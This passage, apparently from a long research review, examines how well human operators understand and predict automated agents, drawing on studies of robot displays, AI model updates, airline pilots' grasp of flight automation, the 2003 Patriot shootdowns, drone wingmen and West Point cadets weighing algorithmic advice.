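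So the display that best helped spectators predict the robot was not the one that best helped anyone build. Accurate predictions may have been of little use for this task, or the builders may never have formed them, since someone laying bricks has less time to study a diagram than someone watching. Paleja and colleagues didn't test the builders' understanding, so the results fit either explanation. The researchers suggest that experts already expected roughly what the robot would do and lost time reading about it.

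Each builder used all three displays in random order, which is good evidence that the displays caused the differences in speed, but it doesn't show that mental models did. The division into novices and experts is less reliable because the researchers made it after seeing the data. Builders' opinions of the robot didn't predict their speed, since both novices and experts rated it as more intelligent when they could see the tree.

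### Training people to work with agents

Training can also improve how people work with an agent without improving the result. In two pilot studies with an open-ended design task, Wu, Lange and colleagues (2024, *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams*) found that people who received early guidance on using the AI's help worked with it much more robustly than people who learned at their own pace, but did not perform the task better. Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*) found the same improvement in teamwork in a logistics task, where the guided group also tended to score higher.

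Learning to work with agents in general is different from learning about one agent. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (*Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, March 2026) investigated whether people can efficiently learn general skills for teamwork with agents. Someone who learns to check an agent's work or tell it about a change of plan might get better results but still be unable to predict what it will do. A higher score after such training would therefore not be evidence of a better mental model.

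Researchers could isolate the effect of beliefs by giving all participants the same agent, display and amount of practice, and varying only what they teach them. One group would learn the agent's true rule, and another would get an equally long lesson on something irrelevant to the agent's choices. Everyone would then predict the agent's moves and complete a mission with it. If the first group predicted better and scored higher, differences in practice, workload or the display could not explain the gain.

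### When an update makes beliefs out of date

An operator's correct beliefs about an agent can become false when developers update it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested the effect of updates on the same assembly line. Workers judged 150 objects, and halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the new version failed only on objects that the old one had also got wrong, which the researchers call a *compatible* update. For others, it made new mistakes on objects that the old one had got right.

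Compatible updates improved the team's performance. After an incompatible update, the team did worse than teams that had kept the old, less accurate version.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares, and that the old Marvin gets all of them wrong and everything else right. A worker who knows this presses "compute" for the blue squares and accepts Marvin's recommendations for the other 80. The new Marvin makes only 15 mistakes, all on small blue squares in the compatible update and all on red circles in the incompatible one.

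| Marvin's version and the worker's beliefs | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, correct beliefs | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Compatible update, old beliefs | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Incompatible update, old beliefs | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |
| Either update, corrected beliefs | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

With the incompatible update, the worker loses nearly all their earnings although Marvin has improved. They will eventually earn slightly more than before. Compared with the old version, they earn 3 cents less on each object they judge with old beliefs and 0.2 cents more on each one they judge with corrected beliefs, so they need 15 objects with corrected beliefs to make up for one with old beliefs.

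Workers in the experiment had only 75 objects left after the update. To break even in that time, a worker in this example would have to relearn Marvin's errors within about five objects, during which Marvin would probably make no more than one mistake. The experiment's incompatible updates may have been less extreme than this example, but workers still had little time to recover. The result is good evidence that an update can do harm at first, but little evidence of whether the team would be better off after a month.

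Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In the example, the incompatible update scores 65 / 80, or about 0.81. Real updates can score lower. The researchers trained AIs to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new versions were more accurate, but their compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. A 25-fold increase in training data is drastic, so routine updates may be less disruptive. The researchers also found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy by penalizing new mistakes during training.

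*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that updates cause the most trouble for people who are already familiar with a system and confident in it. Newcomers would be checking the system's output anyway. The paper also argues that people relearn more slowly if they can't tell how the system's reasoning has changed.

### Agents that change during use

Some agents change in response to the operator's corrections, and people are not good at noticing when a change makes the agent worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, the program switched to whichever available policy best matched the person's corrections. Among people who had to accept every switch, 74% of switches improved the agent on the map they had just corrected,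 but only 65% improved it across 18 different maps.

Other participants saw the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. When the new version was worse overall, people who watched both on the map they had just corrected chose the better one only 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. That map probably misled them because the new version was most likely to have improved there. People who watched both on a map where the versions' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time. However, they were less likely to feel that the demonstration had shown how their corrections changed the agent.

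Solomon and colleagues tested whether people could pick the better version of the agent, not whether they could predict its moves. The agent changed only between rounds, and participants knew when it had changed. If an agent learns continuously during a mission, the operator may not know there is anything to relearn.

Operators can test an agent themselves. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes users who tried an AI on moves with seemingly obvious answers before deciding how to divide later work with it. Such tests could reveal a serious new fault, but not one that appears only in difficult or unusual cases.

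Agents built on language models can change in even more ways. The company that supplies the model may replace it, a developer may rewrite the agent's instructions, and the agent may carry notes from one job to the next. Its answers can also vary when nothing has changed, because such models usually generate text partly at random. An operator who sees a new mistake has to decide whether the agent has changed or has always made that mistake occasionally. This resembles the assembly-line condition in which Marvin sometimes failed on objects of every kind and workers hardly improved.

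A team that relies on such an agent could run a fixed set of tasks several times after every known change. It could then show operators the tasks that the agent used to get right and now gets wrong before the next mission, since their trust in the agent is out of date on those tasks.

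## How well do trained operators understand the systems they use?

Airline pilots also have to keep up with software that changes. In a survey published in 1992, pilots at one airline sent in 54 reports of a flight computer rejecting what they had typed. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which did not all accept entries in the same format.

These airline pilots are useful to study because they are professionals who train on their systems and then fly with them for years. Most experiments on mental models of agents use students or people recruited online, who spend only minutes or hours with a system.

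Sarter and Woods (1993) report a survey and a simulator experiment in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. Both concern the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, which can fly a route the pilots have entered. The system is closer to an autopilot than to a teammate, but it has many modes and sometimes switches between them without a command, so pilots have to predict what it will do.

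### What airline pilots reported

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire about cockpit automation to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had had trouble with the automation may have been more likely to reply, so these figures could be too high for the airline as a whole.

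The pilots' descriptions of particular incidents are more informative. In 25 reports, pilots wrote that they could not picture the descent path the computer had calculated, so they could not always anticipate or understand what it did to stay on that path. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. For example, if a pilot sets too steep a climb and the airspeed drops out of range, the system switches modes and stops holding the chosen rate of climb so that the airspeed can recover.

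In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew levelled off but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. The aircraft then flew past the point where it should have started down, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the crew worked out why. When they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path. The crew knew what the system was for and roughly where it would start the descent, but not that the descent depended on the cruising altitude they had entered earlier.

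### Scenario questions in a simulator

Sarter and Woods used these reports to design a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots flew it individually, with an instructor as co-pilot. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in computerized cockpits, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. During quiet parts of the flight, the researchers asked the pilots what the system would do in situations such as an equipment failure. They also introduced some problems without warning.

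Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse on other parts of the test.

| What the pilot had to do or explain | Correct |
|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 of 20 |
| Name the two main mode indications during the takeoff run | 5 of 20 |
| Give the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 |
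| Name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 of 20 |
| Explain how the system holds its speed in one type of descent | 9 of 20 |
| Explain the same for the other type of descent | 8 of 20 |
| Explain the effect of losing the glideslope signal above 1,500 feet | 54% |
| Explain the effect of losing it below 1,500 feet | 15% |

The glideslope is a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The percentages in the last two rows are consistent with only 13 pilots answering those questions, so the others apparently skipped them.

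The aborted takeoff at 40 knots is the clearest example. Most pilots said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the engines and brake. But they also needed to disconnect the automatic throttles, which otherwise push the levers forward again at speeds below 64 knots. Sixteen pilots left out that step. At most six of them were trainees, so at least ten of the 14 experienced pilots left it out.

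Seven pilots knew no way to leave the approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the beams. Another seven gave confident-sounding answers that included at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't, such as pressing the approach button again. A pilot near the ground who has to turn away from another aircraft may not have time to try both.

Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees had trouble programming a temporary descent to avoid traffic, but none of the experienced pilots did. All six trainees failed to say what would happen if they set too steep a climb, compared with five of the 14 experienced pilots. But Sarter and Woods found major differences on only three tasks, probably because pilots rarely abort a takeoff at low speed or lose the glideslope. They may fly a thousand ordinary hours without finding out that their beliefs are wrong. A search-game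 pilot who never sees the seven-target threshold take effect has the same problem.

Some of the failures involved knowledge that pilots had but did not apply, which Sarter and Woods call *inert knowledge*. Three pilots knew how the automatic throttles behaved during takeoff but did not use that knowledge when they described how to abort. These pilots could easily have scored full marks on a written quiz.

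The results are not a fair estimate of how much pilots knew overall, because the researchers chose situations that other pilots had already found confusing. Some mistakes might also have mattered less in a real aircraft. Two pilots argued afterwards that they could have held the throttles back by hand, although Sarter and Woods doubt that a pilot who didn't expect the levers to move would have been ready to do so. Still, a few targeted questions revealed large gaps in the knowledge of licensed, formally trained and experienced pilots.

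### Did the pilots know about the gaps?

Sarter and Woods thought that some pilots did not understand their systems well. At least one pilot made comments afterwards such as "I never knew that I did not know this." The researchers also judged that the experienced pilots had more problems, and more serious ones, in the simulator than the survey answers would suggest.

That comparison is weak evidence of poor calibration. The survey asked pilots whether there were any features they didn't understand, and a pilot who agreed might have had one feature in mind or 20. The researchers did not ask the simulator pilots how sure they were of each answer. The comments do show that a professional can lack a belief about a situation without noticing, because the situation has never come up.

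Sarter and Woods blame the cockpit design as well as the pilots. When the glideslope signal failed, the system indicated the failure by removing symbols from a display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking straight at the display. With so little feedback, pilots struggle to follow what the system is doing and to learn from experience how it works.

Woods and Sarter (1997), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, describe "automation surprises" on the Airbus A320, in which the automation acted unexpectedly or failed to act as pilots had anticipated. Reporting on a US Federal Aviation Administration review, the aviation journalist Learmount wrote of considerable evidence that pilots often understood automation poorly. A fatal accident at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, in which the pilot tried to overpower the autopilot by force, had prompted the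 review.

Two decades later, the field survey *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) still described such surprises as a significant safety concern. Today's pilots might not score as badly as the 20 in the simulator, since both aircraft and training have changed.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Military operators sometimes have to decide within seconds whether to trust a machine. Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can launch missiles at them automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. They destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

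The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the Tornado in 2004. Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. Several things had gone wrong, and only some of them concerned the crew's understanding:

- **The system.** Its criteria for recognizing such missiles were too broad for the threat that Iraq actually posed.
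- **Equipment and procedure.** The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot unit was also operating without its own full set of communications equipment, so it had a limited picture of the aircraft nearby.
- **The crew's understanding.** Their training had concentrated on general types of threat, not on the particular threats in Iraq or on how to spot a false alarm.

A better mental model might have helped the crew. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had about a minute to decide, and they had a strong reason not to wait because they believed a missile was coming straight at them. Even if they had known that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile, they would have had little to check the classification against.

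In the F/A-18 case, the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the war. It criticized the identification equipment, the poor sharing of information between units, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews had learned to trust the software. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied Patriot crews after the shootdowns, argued that their training relied too much on rote drills and did too little to develop the expertise needed to supervise the system.

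These inquiries explain particular decisions, but they do not show how many Patriot crews shared those beliefs or whether better-trained crews would have held their fire.

Telling operators to distrust the machine would not be safe either. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

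### Pilots and drone wingmen

The US Air Force is preparing fighter pilots to direct autonomous aircraft in flight, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled one of them, a YFQ-44A, from the cockpit for the first time. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that the pilot gave high-level tactical instructions, and the drone's software carried them out through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that several of the drones had flown together and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range.

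This division of work resembles Priorities mode in the search game, where the pilot sets limits and the aircraft chooses its actions within them. The pilot therefore needs to know how the software will carry out an instruction, such as whether a drone sent to cover an area will turn aside for an enemy aircraft it meets on the way. A flight can go perfectly without showing whether the pilot could have predicted this.

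The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes tests done before a live missile launch in July, which assessed the drone rather than operators' understanding of it. They include checks of how the drone handled with a weapon attached, whether the data link worked and whether the drone carried out operators' commands precisely. A drone can pass all of these checks and still surprise its pilot, because a command can leave several choices open.

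On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned that operators already face more mental work than they can handle in real time, and that connecting them to the drones' sensors could overwhelm them with data (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). He wants the controls to be as simple to use as a phone, which is complex inside but does what people expect when they touch it.

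A simple, phone-like screen would help pilots manage the amount of information. But unlike a phone, which mostly waits for its owner to touch it, a drone wingman keeps making choices after the pilot has looked away. If the screen hides the conditions that govern those choices, it may be easy to use and still leave the pilot unable to predict what the aircraft will do. Designers will have to work out which few conditions a pilot needs to know.

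Predicting what every drone will do also gets harder as the number of drones grows. Trevithick notes that proposals range from three to eight drones per crewed fighter. Suppose a pilot predicts each drone's next move correctly 90% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the pilot is right about all three drones 73% of the time (0.9³) and about all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). If the drones all run the same software, the mistakes will probably not be independent. The pilot would then be right about the whole group more often, but one false belief about the software could make the pilot wrong about every drone at once.

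### West Point cadets and advice from an algorithm

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to judge from pictures whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

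Nobody talked to a chatbot in the experiment that Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented as a study of trust in chatbots. The experiment also didn't compare cadets who had received some training with cadets who hadn't, so the headline overstates the evidence.

On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at trials where the AI's advice was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

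The cadets may have resisted bad advice partly because they were better at recognizing aircraft. In practice rounds they identified 77% correctly, while the public identified 52%, about what guessing would produce. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice pictures measure skill only roughly. Knowledge of and experience with AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, so there is less reason to think the cadets' AI education explains the difference. The three years between the two surveys, during which AI tools became far more common, could also explain some of it.

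A better sign that the cadets were thinking about the adviser is that they changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that it had been extensively tested, but in 4.6% when they read that testing was still going on. Members of the public changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases. Paying attention to a system's record is sensible, but it doesn't require knowing how that particular system works or when it fails.

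Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because it probably counts people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The number of trials in the calculation roughly matches the number of all easier trials with AI advice.

The researchers used the cadets as stand-ins for military officers. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the paper, told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military average. The cadets had also never operated the system that advised them, whereas a Patriot crew or a fighter pilot would train on theirs.

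### What the rules require

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets out US policy on autonomous weapons. As the National Academies committee describes it, the 2012 version required that trained operators be able to understand the interface readily and that the department train them adequately. The 2023 version kept both requirements and also calls for training that helps operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. It does not prescribe a comprehension test or a minimum score for individual operators.

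An international declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, takes a similar approach. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that states should train personnel to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations" of the systems they use. The declaration lets each state decide what is sufficient.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, but its rules for high-risk civilian systems are a useful comparison. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can properly understand each system's capacities and limitations, notice faults, and override or stop it. The article also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence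 and training. Neither article requires those people to pass a test on the particular system.

An organization could therefore formally meet all these requirements with a sensible interface and training attendance records. The experienced airline pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study had completed their training and used their system for years, yet most left out a necessary step when describing how to abort a takeoff.

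According to the National Academies, a NATO working group concluded that people have meaningful control over an AI system only if they can predict its behaviour and the effects of the environment, among other conditions. An examiner can score those predictions. Cropsey wants the Air Force to make its mistakes with drone wingmen in simulators before it makes them in the air. During one of those simulations, an instructor could pause and ask the pilot what the drone will do next.
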